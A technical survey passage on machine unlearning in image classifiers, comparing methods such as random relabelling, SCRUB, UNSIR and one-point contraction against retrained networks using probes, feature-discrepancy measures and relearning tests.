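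To test this in real networks, the researchers applied the unlearning methods to the classifier's weights only. Random relabelling reduced accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class to zero, as it had when changing every layer, and accuracy on the other classes was 93.4% rather than 92.9%. Fine-tuning the classifier alone also reduced accuracy on the data to be forgotten to zero, whereas fine-tuning the whole network had left it at 48%. The exception was a projection method, which failed to remove three classes at once whether it changed the whole network or only the classifier.

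Their remedy replaces each class's classifier weights with the mean feature vector of that class and recomputes the means during unlearning. The weights for "airplane" therefore stay aligned with the airplane features, so a method can lower the airplane score only by changing the features themselves. The next table shows the results for one forgotten CIFAR-10 class.

| Method | Probe accuracy, ordinary classifier | Probe accuracy, class-mean classifier | Forget accuracy, class-mean classifier |
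|---|---|---|---|
| Random relabelling | 92% | 86% | 81% |
| SalUn | 93% | 85% | 78% |
| Ascent plus training on retained data | 67% | 68% | 55% |
| SCRUB | 75% | 61% | 34% |
| UNSIR | 85% | 31% | 13% |

The relabelling methods forgot almost nothing once they could no longer forget through the classifier. The researchers write that their remedy consistently leaves less information than retraining, but the relabelling methods stayed above the retrained model's 77%. With twenty Tiny ImageNet classes removed, only UNSIR fell below the retrained level of 30%. It fell below the retrained level in all six tests, but its accuracy on retained classes was 0.4 to 4.5 points lower than the original network's. Whether 31% is better than 77% depends on the owner's goal, and it is an overshoot if the owner wants the network to resemble a retrained model.

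### Undoing the change with a linear map

Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *One-Point Contraction*, reverse unlearning with a single matrix. Let $h_o(x)$ be the original network's features for an image and $h_u(x)$ the unlearned network's. They find

$$W^*=\arg\min_W\sum_x\|h_o(x)-W\,h_u(x)\|^2$$

over a small set of images outside the forget set. This is ordinary least squares, and it takes seconds. They then pass the translated features $W^*h_u(x)$ to the original classifier. Across 14 unlearning methods, on CIFAR-10 and on the photographs of house numbers in the SVHN dataset, this brought forget accuracy to within 5 to 15% of the original network's. Jung and colleagues conclude that current methods apply an invertible distortion that hides the information from one particular classifier.

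The procedure is more a diagnostic than an attack, because it needs the original network, and anyone who has that network already has the forgotten knowledge. A second version trains a new classifier to predict the labels directly from the unlearned network's features. This version needs labelled images that include the forgotten classes, but not the original network, and it recovered about as much of the forgotten knowledge as the first.

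The first version of the work, *OPC* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2025), covers 12 methods and applies the same map to retrained models. With three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes forgotten, the map recovered 70% accuracy on the forget set from the retrained model and 87 to 99% from the unlearned networks. On SVHN, it recovered 88% from the retrained model and 92 to 99% from the unlearned networks. The original network's accuracy on SVHN was 99.5%, so even a model that never trained on the forgotten digits would count as "within 15%". Digits share strokes, so a network trained on seven of them has most of the features it needs to recognize the other three. The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence that unlearning left information about the forgotten classes in the network, because the gap between the retrained and unlearned networks is wider.

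Jung and colleagues also reconstructed forgotten pictures from the gradients of unlearned networks. The attack also worked on the retrained model, which had never trained on those pictures. It recovered each picture from that picture's exact gradient, so the result shows little about what the network retains.

They also solved directly for a new classifier, leaving the hidden layers unchanged and requiring scores of zero on every forget image. On CIFAR-10, this classifier got 0.4% of the forget set right and 95.3% of the retained test images, compared with 94.4% for the original. It got the same perfect score as the retrained model on a standard membership test.

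Their proposed method, one-point contraction, pulls all the forget images towards a single point, the origin. If $m(x)$ is the list of scores that the network gives the labels, the method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\text{classification loss}\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|m(x)\|.$$

A short score vector limits how confident the network can be. With $C$ classes and a score vector of length at most $r$, no label can get a probability above $e^{v}/(e^{v}+C-1)$, where $v=r\sqrt{C/(C-1)}$. For ten classes, that is 24% at length 1 and 11% at length 0.1, close to the 10% of pure guessing. Retrained models already show a slight tendency in this direction, giving images of a forgotten class shorter feature vectors and less certain predictions than images of retained classes, and the method takes that tendency to its limit.

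When three CIFAR-10 classes were forgotten, the linear map recovered only 45% accuracy after contraction, and a new classifier recovered 33%. Accuracy on retained test images was 93.1%, compared with 91.7% for the retrained model. The method took 29% as long as retraining.

The 33% is what one would expect if all the forget images had merged into one point and the new classifier gave that point one of the three forgotten labels. The features no longer show whether an image is an airplane, a car or a bird, but they still mark it as forgotten. This separation is a sign of failure for an owner who wants to match the retrained model. Jung and colleagues say they put thorough forgetting ahead of that match. When they removed a random tenth of the SVHN training images, the contracted network labelled 7% of them correctly, while the retrained model labelled 93% correctly.

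The contraction also acts only at the end of the network. The earlier layers must still carry the information that distinguishes an airplane from a ship, or the network could not send the airplane to the origin and the ship elsewhere.

### How deep the leftovers go

Yu and colleagues probed a ResNet-18 at three depths. In their setting, two parties each process half of every image and send their features to a third party, which holds the labels, so hidden features are easy to access. The table gives the forgetting gap, in percentage points, for boundary unlearning, a method that shifts the border between the forgotten class and its neighbours.

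| Dataset | After the first block | After the second block | Last layer before the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.5 | +4.5 | +4.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.6 | −0.5 | +5.1 |
| Chest X-rays | +5.3 | +11.2 | +15.9 |

On the two photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the early layers of the unlearned network held no more information about the forgotten class than those of a retrained network. The unlearned network held more from the second block onward on CIFAR-10, and only in the last layer on CIFAR-100. On the X-rays it held more at every depth, and the excess tripled from the first layer to the last.

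Running the method for longer did not help. After 20 passes through the data, the CIFAR-10 gap had shrunk to 0.6 points, but accuracy on the retained classes had dropped to 22%. On the X-rays, the gap was still about 16 points and accuracy on the retained classes was 68%.

A more flexible probe closes most of the gap between the two networks on CIFAR-10, but not on the X-rays. When Yu and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small two-layer network, the retrained model's score on CIFAR-10 rose from 83.3% to 86.7%, while the unlearned network's fell from 88.1% to 87.1%. This reduced the gap from 4.8 points to 0.4. The retrained model held nearly the same information as the unlearned one, but in a form that a linear probe could not fully read. On the X-rays, the gap was still 12 points, so the unlearned network did hold more information there.

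None of the methods Yu and colleagues tested combined high accuracy on retained classes, low forget accuracy and a small gap. They call this a trilemma, but do not claim to have proved that no method can meet all three conditions. The result may depend on how the methods were set up. UNSIR kept only 23% accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 classes in their experiments, but *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports 92%. In that paper, SCRUB came close to meeting all three conditions for a single class. It labelled none of the forget set correctly, kept 91% accuracy on the other classes and had a probe score 3 points below the retrained model's.

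These audits removed whole classes or random images, never part of a class, so the hospital with the withdrawn camera cannot use them to estimate how much its network would retain. The hospital also could not use a probe to check whether the network had forgotten fifty patients who withdrew consent, because probes do no better than chance on scattered images. Yu and colleagues suggest membership tests for such requests.

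### Whether shared neurons serve related things

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested on language models appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. In a companion study, they found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to the fact.

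Together, the two findings suggest that overlap with related knowledge is the main obstacle to removal, which agrees with Cammarata's argument about image networks. But unrelated facts can also overlap, as an example from Shone and Dunlap shows. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both when the model names the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's only function is to supply the name, but both facts depend on it, so switching it off to remove the program could damage the answer about the Gospel.

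In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a language model's computations can be described using as few neurons as features from the separately trained tools researchers had preferred. This makes it practical to list the neurons behind a forgotten fact, but retained facts can also use those neurons, even when the list is short. Nobody has yet used such a list to explain why a forgotten class can still be detected in an image classifier's hidden layers.

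### Needed features or an incomplete objective

The features may survive because retained tasks need them, or because the training objective never required the network to remove them. Comparison with retrained models roughly separates these explanations. For one CIFAR-10 class, probe accuracy was 94% with the original features, 77% after retraining on the retained classes alone, and 92% after random relabelling. Training on the forgotten class therefore added 17 points, and relabelling left 15 of them in place. Retained tasks did not need the features behind those 15 points, since the retrained model lacked them and labelled the retained classes slightly better than the original network did.

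How much the retained classes contribute to probe accuracy depends on what else is in the data. When twenty Tiny ImageNet classes were forgotten, probe accuracy was 66% for the original network, 55 to 64% after unlearning, and only 30% for the retrained network. The retained classes therefore accounted for only about half of the accuracy that remained after unlearning.

Changing the objective changes the features, as one would expect if the objective were at fault. *Erase at the Core* (2026) attaches extra classifiers to intermediate layers and trains the network to forget at each one, which made the hidden layers much less similar to the original network's. In *FG-OrIU* (2026), a new classifier trained on frozen features recovered 15 to 70% of the original performance on forgotten classes after earlier methods, but recovery failed after the paper's own method, which also constrains the features.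 Lower similarity or recovery doesn't by itself show selective forgetting, because damaged features would produce it too. The class-mean results are more convincing. UNSIR's probe score on CIFAR-10 fell from 85% to 31% while its accuracy on the retained classes stayed at 91.8%, so the hidden layers could have lost this information without further reducing that accuracy.

Removal can also harm the retained classes. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) scores each layer by how much less separable the forgotten class becomes, minus the accuracy lost on retained classes. Existing methods often scored near or below zero, so their loss of retained accuracy roughly matched or exceeded the drop in separability. The class-mean classifier also lost more retained accuracy on datasets with more classes. Its retained accuracy was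 about 1 point lower than ordinary UNSIR's on CIFAR-100 and 4 points lower on Tiny ImageNet. Two hundred classes probably share more features than ten do, so this is some evidence that retained tasks depended on part of what UNSIR removed. It is not conclusive, because the class-mean classifier is less flexible than an ordinary one and might have lost some of that accuracy without any unlearning.

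## Comparing unlearned features with those of a retrained network

Linear probes detect what remains of the forgotten data, but deleting data can also change what a network learns about the remaining data, because it changes which cues predict the labels. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) therefore argue in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* that, to match the retrained model, an unlearning method may have to build features the original network never had, as well as remove existing ones.

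### A feature that only retraining learns

Suppose every photograph at the hospital carries a clinic stamp that predicts the diagnosis. Two spots on the retina also predict it, but only in combination. On most cameras, the spots have the same colour in diseased eyes and different colours in healthy ones. On the old camera, the pattern is reversed. If the old camera also records colours much more strongly, its few photographs can cancel the evidence from all the others. A network trained on everything then has only the stamp to learn from, but a network retrained without the old camera's photographs can also use the spots.

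Dolgova and colleagues analyse such a case mathematically. The stamp represents a shortcut, an easy cue that works everywhere. The combination of spots represents an XOR ("exclusive or") feature, which depends on whether two values match. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent coin tosses with the same two values, $\varepsilon$ is the forget set's share of the data, and $c$ is the strength of the shortcut.

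| | Label $y$ | Shortcut $s$ | Pair of values $\tilde z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | $z_1z_2$ | $cy$ | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(z_1,z_2)$ |
| Forget set | $-z_1z_2$ | $cy$ | $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\,(z_1,z_2)$ |

If the forget set is 1% of the data, the product of the two values is ±0.01 for a retained example and ±0.99 for a forget example. Its average agreement with the label over all the data is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

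The network is small enough to follow exactly:

$$f(s,\tilde z)=as+\tfrac12(u\cdot\tilde z)^2-\tfrac12(v\cdot\tilde z)^2.$$

The two squares can produce the XOR feature, since $(z_1+z_2)^2-(z_1-z_2)^2=4z_1z_2$. Training starts with $a=0$ and with $u$ and $v$ equal. On the full data, the examples' effects on $u$ and $v$ cancel out, so the squares keep cancelling, only $a$ grows, and the original network never learns the XOR feature. On the retain set alone, $u$ and $v$ move apart. If a feature's strength is measured by how much its values vary across the data, the XOR feature eventually becomes stronger than the shortcut by any given factor.

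This holds for any forget set smaller than half the data, but only in the limit of infinite training. With a 1% forget set, $c=1$ and starting weights of 0.1, the paper's equations imply that the XOR feature needs more than $10^{300}$ steps at a learning rate of 1 to overtake the shortcut. With $c=0.1$ it needs only about 9,000, but the forget inputs are then eight times as large as the retained ones, so the two sets look very different. The theorem establishes that a tiny deletion can change which feature dominates, but not that this happens in training runs of ordinary length.

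Random relabelling does not reproduce the change. It trains the network towards favouring neither label on forget examples, which happens when the XOR feature grows until it cancels the shortcut on those examples. In a retained example the product of the two values is 99 times smaller, so the same XOR feature contributes only about 1% as much as the shortcut. The ratio of shortcut strength to XOR feature strength settles at $(1-\varepsilon)/2\varepsilon$, or 49.5 for a 1% forget set, whereas under retraining it falls to zero. Training on the retain set at the same time does not change this limit.

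Gradient ascent reaches the retrained balance between the two features, but slowly. The original network is confident about the forget examples, so the gradient of their loss is tiny. With the same 1% forget set and $c=1$, ascent takes a share of the original training time that approaches 88% as that training gets longer. With a stronger shortcut or smaller starting weights, the share approaches 100%.

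An unlearned network can also differ from a retrained one because of the order in which it saw its training data. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) consider linear models trained on the same datasets in different orders, which end up with slightly different weights. Gradient ascent on the forget set amplifies part of that difference at every step, so after enough steps at most one of two such models can be close to the retrained one. Their result does not cover methods that also use retained data.

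### How equal outputs hide different features

An owner who checks only outputs may not notice any of this. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) gives a short proof. A ten-label classifier computes its scores as ten weighted sums of a ResNet-18's 512 features, so at least 502 independent directions in feature space affect no score. Two networks give identical outputs if their only difference is a shift in the forget images' features along one of those directions.

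The unlearned and retrained networks' scores can stop matching as soon as someone updates the classifier. A training step on image $x_i$ adds a multiple of its features $h(x_i)$ to the classifier's weights, which changes the scores of another image $x_j$ in proportion to the dot product $h(x_i)\cdot h(x_j)$. Suppose the classifier's only score equals the first of two features. The retrained network gives a forget photograph and a retained photograph the same features, (1, 0), while the unlearned network gives them (1, 2) and (1, −2), so every score is 1. Adding a tenth of the forget photograph's features to the weights raises the retained photograph's score to 1.1 in the retrained network but lowers it to 0.7 in the unlearned one.

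Dolgova and colleagues prove the general version. Let $F_i$ hold a network's scores on all images after one step of size $\eta$ on image $i$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that image's scores. If the retrained network (r) and the unlearned one (u) agree on all outputs beforehand, then

$$\sum_i\frac{\|F_i^{r}-F_i^{u}\|^2}{\eta^2\|g_i\|^2}=\sum_{i,j}\big(h_r(x_i)\cdot h_r(x_j)-h_u(x_i)\cdot h_u(x_j)\big)^2.$$

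The networks stay in agreement after every such step only if all the dot products match. Rotating the whole feature space doesn't affect this agreement, because it leaves the dot products unchanged. The size of any disagreement depends on $g_i$, which is small for images the network already labels confidently and correctly, and large when someone teaches the network the forgotten labels again.

### Missing features and extra features

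A single retrained network is an unreliable reference, because networks with different random starts learn different features. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, took the 50 main directions of variation from each of 20 CIFAR-10 networks. They defined a feature as the pattern of values that a set of images takes along one of these directions. After merging the patterns that matched across networks, they had 680 left of the original 1,000.

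Dolgova and colleagues adopt this definition and compare groups of 20 networks. They merge matching patterns within the retrained group, which gives each feature $t$ an average pattern $c_t$ and an average strength $w_t$. Let $\rho_t$ be the highest correlation, ignoring sign, between $c_t$ and any main pattern in the unlearned group. The feature discrepancy is

$$D(\text{retrained},\text{unlearned})=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t w_t^2d_t^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}},\qquad d_t=\sqrt{1-\min(1,\rho_t/\gamma)^2},$$

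where $\gamma$ is the correlation that counts as a full match. If the retrained networks have two features with strengths 3 and 1, and the unlearned networks lack only the weaker one, the discrepancy is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32. If they lack only the stronger one, it is 0.95.

$D(\text{retrained},\text{unlearned})$ measures the features that the unlearned networks are missing, and $D(\text{unlearned},\text{retrained})$ measures the features they have in excess. A two-sided score weights the excess by the ratio of the unlearned group's total strength to the retrained group's, then adds the squares of the two values.

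Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the usual similarity score, compares the dot products between examples' features in two networks and equals 1 when the features have the same geometry. It is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish missing features from extra ones. It can also mislead when retrained networks differ a lot from one another. In a test with ResNet-56, the unlearning method AMUN came at least as close to a retrained network as a second retrained network did.

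The discrepancy is also lenient because a feature needs a match in only one of the 20 unlearned networks, and a matched feature can have the wrong strength without penalty. A high discrepancy is therefore better evidence of a mismatch than a low one is of success.

### Eight methods on CIFAR-100

The main experiment used ViT-Tiny, a small transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It had trained on ImageNet-21k, a large image collection, before it learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, which form 20 broad groups of five. Dolgova and colleagues removed one whole class from each group, a fifth of the training data.

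Networks retrained without the deleted data lacked some features of the original networks and had others that the originals lacked, in similar amounts. On the forget images, no unlearning method brought the features close to those of the retrained networks. Some methods left them close to the original features, and others moved them far from the original features.

To test how useful each network's features were for a later task, the researchers froze them and trained a new classifier on Flowers-102, which contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The table compares the results with the accuracies from before this step. Representation Unlearning modifies features directly, AMUN trains on adversarially altered versions of the images to be forgotten, and the local teacher is Dolgova and Stich's method.

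| Network | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Missing features on flowers | Flowers accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100% | 0% | 0 | 90.29% |
| Influence unlearning | 100% | 100% | 0.050 | 89.69% |
| Representation Unlearning | 100% | 2.8% | 0.079 | 85.61% |
| Local teacher | 97.4% | 0% | 0.099 | 85.49% |
| Ascent plus training on retained data | 97.2% | 0% | 0.144 | 84.44% |
| SalUn | 94.9% | 0.9% | 0.134 | 80.40% |
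| Fine-tuning | 94.1% | 0.3% | 0.139 | 79.62% |
| AMUN | 93.7% | 2.1% | 0.151 | 78.00% |
| Random relabelling | 93.3% | 0.4% | 0.160 | 75.46% |

Networks that lacked more of the retrained network's features generally did worse in tests on flowers and on photographs of pets. Influence unlearning did well because it barely changed the network.

The flower result supports the paper's thesis less strongly than it appears to. The original network, with no unlearning, scored 89.71% and had a discrepancy of only 0.049. It therefore already had nearly all the features that matter for flowers, and the unlearning methods must have damaged them. This damage falls outside the original task, and avoiding it would not have required any new features. Ordinary retain accuracy also predicts the damage. It ranks the eight methods in the same order as flowers accuracy, apart from a tie at 100%, whereas the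 feature discrepancy puts one method out of place. An owner could therefore have taken a 5-point drop in retain accuracy as a warning.

### Relearning

The feature comparison is more informative in the relearning test. The researchers again froze the features, trained a new classifier on the retain set plus half of the forget set, and measured its accuracy on the whole forget set. Among seven of the methods, those with a larger two-sided discrepancy on the forget images were further from the retrained networks' accuracy, some above it and some below. Influence unlearning and the original networks formed a separate cluster, probably because they still had the features that make the forgotten classes easy to learn.

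Representation Unlearning matched retraining more closely in accuracy than any other method, with retain, forget and test accuracies all within 3 points. But it had the largest discrepancy on the forget images and one of the largest gaps after relearning, so the usual accuracy checks would not have revealed the problem.

Yong and colleagues tested relearning differently. They removed one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned each network on five images of that class until it labelled 90% of the class's test images correctly. The table gives each network's CKA with retrained networks on the forget images, and its accuracy on the other classes when it reached 90%.

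| Network | CKA | Runs that recovered | Passes through the five images | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.80 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 0.60 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | 0 of 3 | never | – |

POUR-D and Selective Synaptic Dampening recovered the forgotten class sooner than retrained networks and kept more of their other abilities, so the forgotten knowledge was still easy to recover. SCRUB recovered the class fastest, but only by forgetting everything else. A linear probe had reached almost the same accuracy on the forgotten class for SCRUB (46%) as for retraining (45%), but SCRUB's CKA was well below the range of ten retrained networks.

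However, Amnesiac's features had the lowest CKA with those of a retrained network, and it never relearned the class. CKA measures how much the features differ from a retrained network's, but not whether that difference makes the forgotten class easier or harder to relearn.

### Putting the missing features back

Feature mismatch and later behaviour could be correlated because of a common cause, such as general damage to the network, so Dolgova and colleagues changed the features directly. They paired each unlearned network with the retrained network that had the same random seed, and copied the retrained network's responses for the missing features into $h(x)$ as additional numbers. For the relearning test, they also removed the unlearned network's extra features. They corrected the discrepancy in four stages of roughly a quarter each, and trained a new classifier after each stage.

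With SalUn, adding the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and pets, while adding the same number of random responses did not. Replacing extra features with missing ones also closed much of the relearning gap. A control that replaced the same extra features with random responses also helped, but less, so part of the benefit came from removal alone. For AMUN, that control widened the gap, while the targeted replacement narrowed it. The relearning results also held on forget images not used to construct the change.

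These experiments are better evidence of a cause than the correlations, but the random control for flowers and pets is easy to beat. Its responses were random mixtures of the unlearned network's own features, so they gave a linear classifier nothing new to use. The targeted responses came from a different network that was good at the task. A harder control would copy features from the original network, which did almost as well on flowers as the retrained one. If that helped equally, the benefit would come from repairing damage and would have little to do with which features retraining selects. The procedure also needs a retrained network for every unlearned one, so researchers can use it to diagnose a mismatch but not as an unlearning method.

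### What this means for clean separation

In the XOR example, removing existing features cannot produce the retrained model, because the shortcut is the only feature in the original network that predicts the label. Without it, the network has no useful feature left. Deleting the forget features might therefore not reproduce retraining, even if a network used entirely separate features for forget and retain data. The method would also need enough training on the retained data to learn replacement features.

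It is unclear how often real deletions require new features. Dolgova and colleagues say some deletions may leave the features essentially unchanged. When they removed one digit from a ViT-Tiny trained on house numbers, most methods kept the features close to the originals, and the differences between methods were too small to rank them.

Another of their tests more closely resembles the case of the hospital's withdrawn camera, because it removed only the images in each class that shared a colour. They deleted sea animals photographed against blue borders and plants photographed against green ones from 20 classes of CIFAR-100, which removed 4.64% of the training data. The features of unlearned ResNet-56 networks again differed from those of retrained ones, and the targeted correction again brought SalUn's later behaviour closer to that of a retrained network.

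All of these are small image models, and the comparison requires 20 retrained networks, which would be too expensive for a large commercial model. Part of the pattern also appears at a larger scale. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) removed 100 random classes from a ResNet-50 trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet-1K. Every unlearned network was still more similar to the original than to the retrained one, as measured by CKA. But *AI Engram* (2026) reports a method whose features were closer to the retrained model's than those of competing methods on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the size of the gap depends on the method.

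Researchers also disagree about whether the mismatch is a failure. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) likewise finds that unlearning does not necessarily bring a network's features closer to the retrained model's, and concludes that successful unlearning need not reproduce them. That conclusion is reasonable for a hospital that will never train its network further, because it uses only the outputs. It is riskier for a hospital that plans to adapt its network to a new disease or expects more deletion requests, because each update starts from the features left by the previous one.

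The mismatch matters less to an owner who only wants to suppress a capability, which Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish from undoing the effect of particular examples. Such an owner might well prefer Amnesiac because it resists relearning.

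## Methods that try to separate forgetting from retention

An owner who only wants to suppress a capability still has to protect the retained data most similar to the forget set. Cheng and colleagues designed a method for this situation. They report results separately for this similar data (the adjacent retain set) and the rest of the retained data (the remote retain set). Their main test removes aquarium fish from a ResNet-18 with 20 broad labels. The adjacent set contains the other four kinds of fish, and the remote set contains the remaining 95 kinds of object.

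### Forgetting first, repairing afterwards

Stage one raises the loss on the forget set, $L_f$, while holding the loss on the remote set, $L_m$, at its original value $L_m^0$. It minimises

$$-L_f+\lambda\,(L_m-L_m^0)+\frac{\mu}{2}\,(L_m-L_m^0)^2.$$

The number $\lambda$ starts at zero and grows by $\mu(L_m-L_m^0)$ after each step. Cheng and colleagues set $\mu$ to 10, so if the remote loss stays 0.05 too high, $\lambda$ grows by 0.5 at each step. Training therefore puts more and more weight on the remote data until their loss comes back down, and nobody has to choose a fixed balance in advance. The method also ignores any increase in a forget picture's loss beyond 10, so no single picture dominates.

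Stage one leaves out the adjacent set, because its gradients conflict with those of the forget set. The other fish suffer badly as a result. After this stage the network labelled none of the aquarium fish correctly, and only 0.1% of the other fish. (The paper's table gives these figures for the opposite variant of stage one, but its text and its other results only make sense this way round.)

Stage two lowers the adjacent loss, $L_a$, without undoing stage one. Ordinary training would step against the gradient $\nabla L_a$. Projected training first subtracts the part of $\nabla L_a$ that lies in the plane spanned by $\nabla L_f$ and $\nabla L_m$. To a first approximation, a small step against the remainder lowers $L_a$ and leaves $L_f$ and $L_m$ unchanged.

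The more entangled the sets are, the less of the gradient remains. If $\nabla L_a$ has a cosine of 0.9 with one protected gradient, removing the shared part leaves 44% of its length. With a cosine of 0.99, it leaves only 14%, and the repair becomes slow.

### Why a steady average loss is not enough

When Cheng and colleagues tried ordinary projection, the mean loss on the forget set held steady, as intended, but forget accuracy kept rising. Training on trout also lowers the loss on aquarium fish that look like trout, so the loss on less similar ones has to rise to keep the mean constant.

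Suppose four forgotten pictures have losses of 4, 5, 5 and 6 after stage one. With 20 labels, the most probable label has a probability of at least 1/20, so a correctly labelled picture has a loss of at most $\ln 20\approx 3.0$. The network therefore gets all four pictures wrong. Now suppose the repair changes the losses to 0.1, 4.9, 5 and 10. The mean is still 5, but the network now gives the first picture's true label a probability of about 90%, so forget accuracy has risen from zero to 25%.

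Cheng and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on changes in the whole distribution of losses. They sort the forget losses from the end of stage one, $\bar a_1\le\dots\le\bar a_N$, and the current ones, $\bar b_1\le\dots\le\bar b_N$, and compute the squared Wasserstein distance

$$W_2^2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(\bar a_i-\bar b_i)^2.$$

In the example this is $(3.9^2+0.1^2+0^2+4^2)/4\approx 7.8$. Changing the losses to 3.8, 5, 5.1 and 6.1 also keeps the mean at 5 but gives a value of only 0.015. Because the formula compares sorted lists, two pictures can exchange losses without changing the result.

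Stage two then protects $(1-\alpha)L_f+\alpha W_2^2$ instead of $L_f$ alone, with $\alpha=0.5$. In the example this quantity would jump from 2.5 to 6.4, so the projection resists the change. The mean loss can still fall if the penalty rises by the same amount, but Cheng and colleagues prove a limit on how much accuracy can return this way. If there are $n$ labels, every forget picture has a loss of at least $m>\ln n$ after stage one, and the protected quantity stays constant, then forget accuracy is at most $1/(m-\ln n)^2$. With 20 labels, the limit is 2% for $m=10$ and 25% for $m=5$. It applies to the pictures in the forget set, not to new pictures of the same kind.

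### What happened to the other fish

The table compares the method with retraining and several other methods. DELETE trains the network to copy its own earlier outputs on the pictures to be forgotten, with the true label excluded. GDR adjusts the forget and retain gradients when they conflict, and Munba is designed to balance them by modeling unlearning as a bargaining game.

| Method | Forget accuracy (training pictures) | Adjacent accuracy (test pictures) | Remote accuracy (test pictures) |
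|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Retrained | 38.4% | 83.9% | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 76.7% | 77.8% | 83.9% |
| Munba | 33.8% | 69.8% | 75.3% |
| SCRUB | 4.5% | 54.8% | 75.4% |
| SalUn | 3.2% | 34.9% | 71.8% |
| GDR | 4.9% | 22.3% | 79.9% |
| DELETE | 0% | 2.8% | 82.1% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 0% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

No competing method came close to combining low accuracy on the forgotten class with high accuracy on adjacent classes. Over all 99 retained classes, test accuracy works out to about 79% for DELETE and about 81% for the two-stage method, although the two differ by 75 percentage points on the other fish.

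The separation lowered remote accuracy by 4.2 points, or about 400 of the 9,500 remote test pictures, and adjacent accuracy by 1.8 points, or about seven of 400. The Wasserstein penalty reduced test accuracy on aquarium fish from 14.3% to 2.3%, but also reduced it on the other fish from 87.0% to 78.2%. The 87.0% is higher than the original network's accuracy, probably because the repair made the network more likely to answer "fish". That would also explain why the network recognized some aquarium fish again when the penalty was left out.

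Part of the success comes from the adjustable balance in stage one. In one test, Cheng and colleagues kept the loss on all retained data, including adjacent data, fixed during stage one. Forget accuracy was 7% on training pictures, and adjacent accuracy was 98% on training pictures and 73% on test pictures. The second stage therefore lowered forget accuracy by about 7 points and raised adjacent test accuracy by about 5 points.

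Dolgova and Stich compare unlearning with retraining, and by that standard the two-stage method's adjacent accuracy looks less impressive. The retrained network did almost 6 points better on the other fish, although its results varied by about 4 points between runs. It also still labelled 38% of the forgotten aquarium fish correctly, so the two-stage method is unsuitable for an owner who wants to imitate retraining. The two-stage method took 14 minutes, compared with 70 for retraining.

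### Closer neighbours and other networks

Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with other data and with vision transformers (ViT). The table shows test accuracies before and after applying their method, and for the strongest competing method that forgot a similar amount.

| Forget set and network | Forget accuracy | Adjacent accuracy | Rival's forget and adjacent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
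| Aquarium fish, ResNet-18 | 90% → 2% | 80% → 78% | SCRUB: 7%, 55% |
| Aquarium fish, ViT | 95% → 1% | 92% → 90% | SCRUB: 3%, 90% |
| Dogs among mammals, ViT | 89% → 3% | 95% → 91% | SCRUB: 7%, 82% |
| Mislabelled toxic sentences, RoBERTa | 78% → 14% | 95% → 86% | GDR: 20%, 84% |
| Older women without glasses, ViT | 81% → 25% | 90% → 75% | Selective Synaptic Dampening: 23%, 45% |

With a transformer, SCRUB protected the other fish just as well, so the large advantage on ResNet-18 depends partly on the network.

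In the fourth test, a language model had learned to label every toxic sentence about LGBTQ people as normal. The method had to undo that error without changing how the model labelled harmless sentences about the same people. GDR came within a few points, and its results varied by about 5 points between runs. On the training sentences, retraining left 9% of the errors in place and labelled 94% of the harmless sentences correctly, compared with 12% and 89% for the two-stage method. The retrained model is therefore the better target here, even for an owner who wants the lowest possible forget accuracy.

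The portraits are the hardest case. The network sorts celebrity photographs into four classes by gender and smiling, and the forget set is the photographs in one class of women who are neither young nor wearing glasses. The adjacent photographs differ from these only in age or glasses. The method reduced accuracy on the forget set's training photographs to 2%, but the network still labelled a quarter of new photographs of the same kind correctly. Accuracy on the adjacent test photographs also fell by 15 points. The network had therefore learned to fail on particular photographs more than on the group they belong to.

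To use the method, an owner has to know which retained data are adjacent and which are remote, though mistakes in this division did limited harm. When Cheng and colleagues wrongly put 20% of the other fish into the remote set, adjacent test accuracy fell by less than a point, and forget accuracy on test pictures rose from 2% to 5%. They also built the adjacent set automatically by finding the 20 retained pictures with the closest features to each forget picture, then taking the 10% of the retain set that appeared most often in these lists. They report comparable results.

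The hospital with the withdrawn camera would need this kind of automatic division. That camera photographed every disease, so every retained photograph shares a label with some of the photographs to be forgotten. Dividing the retained photographs by label would therefore leave no remote set for stage one.

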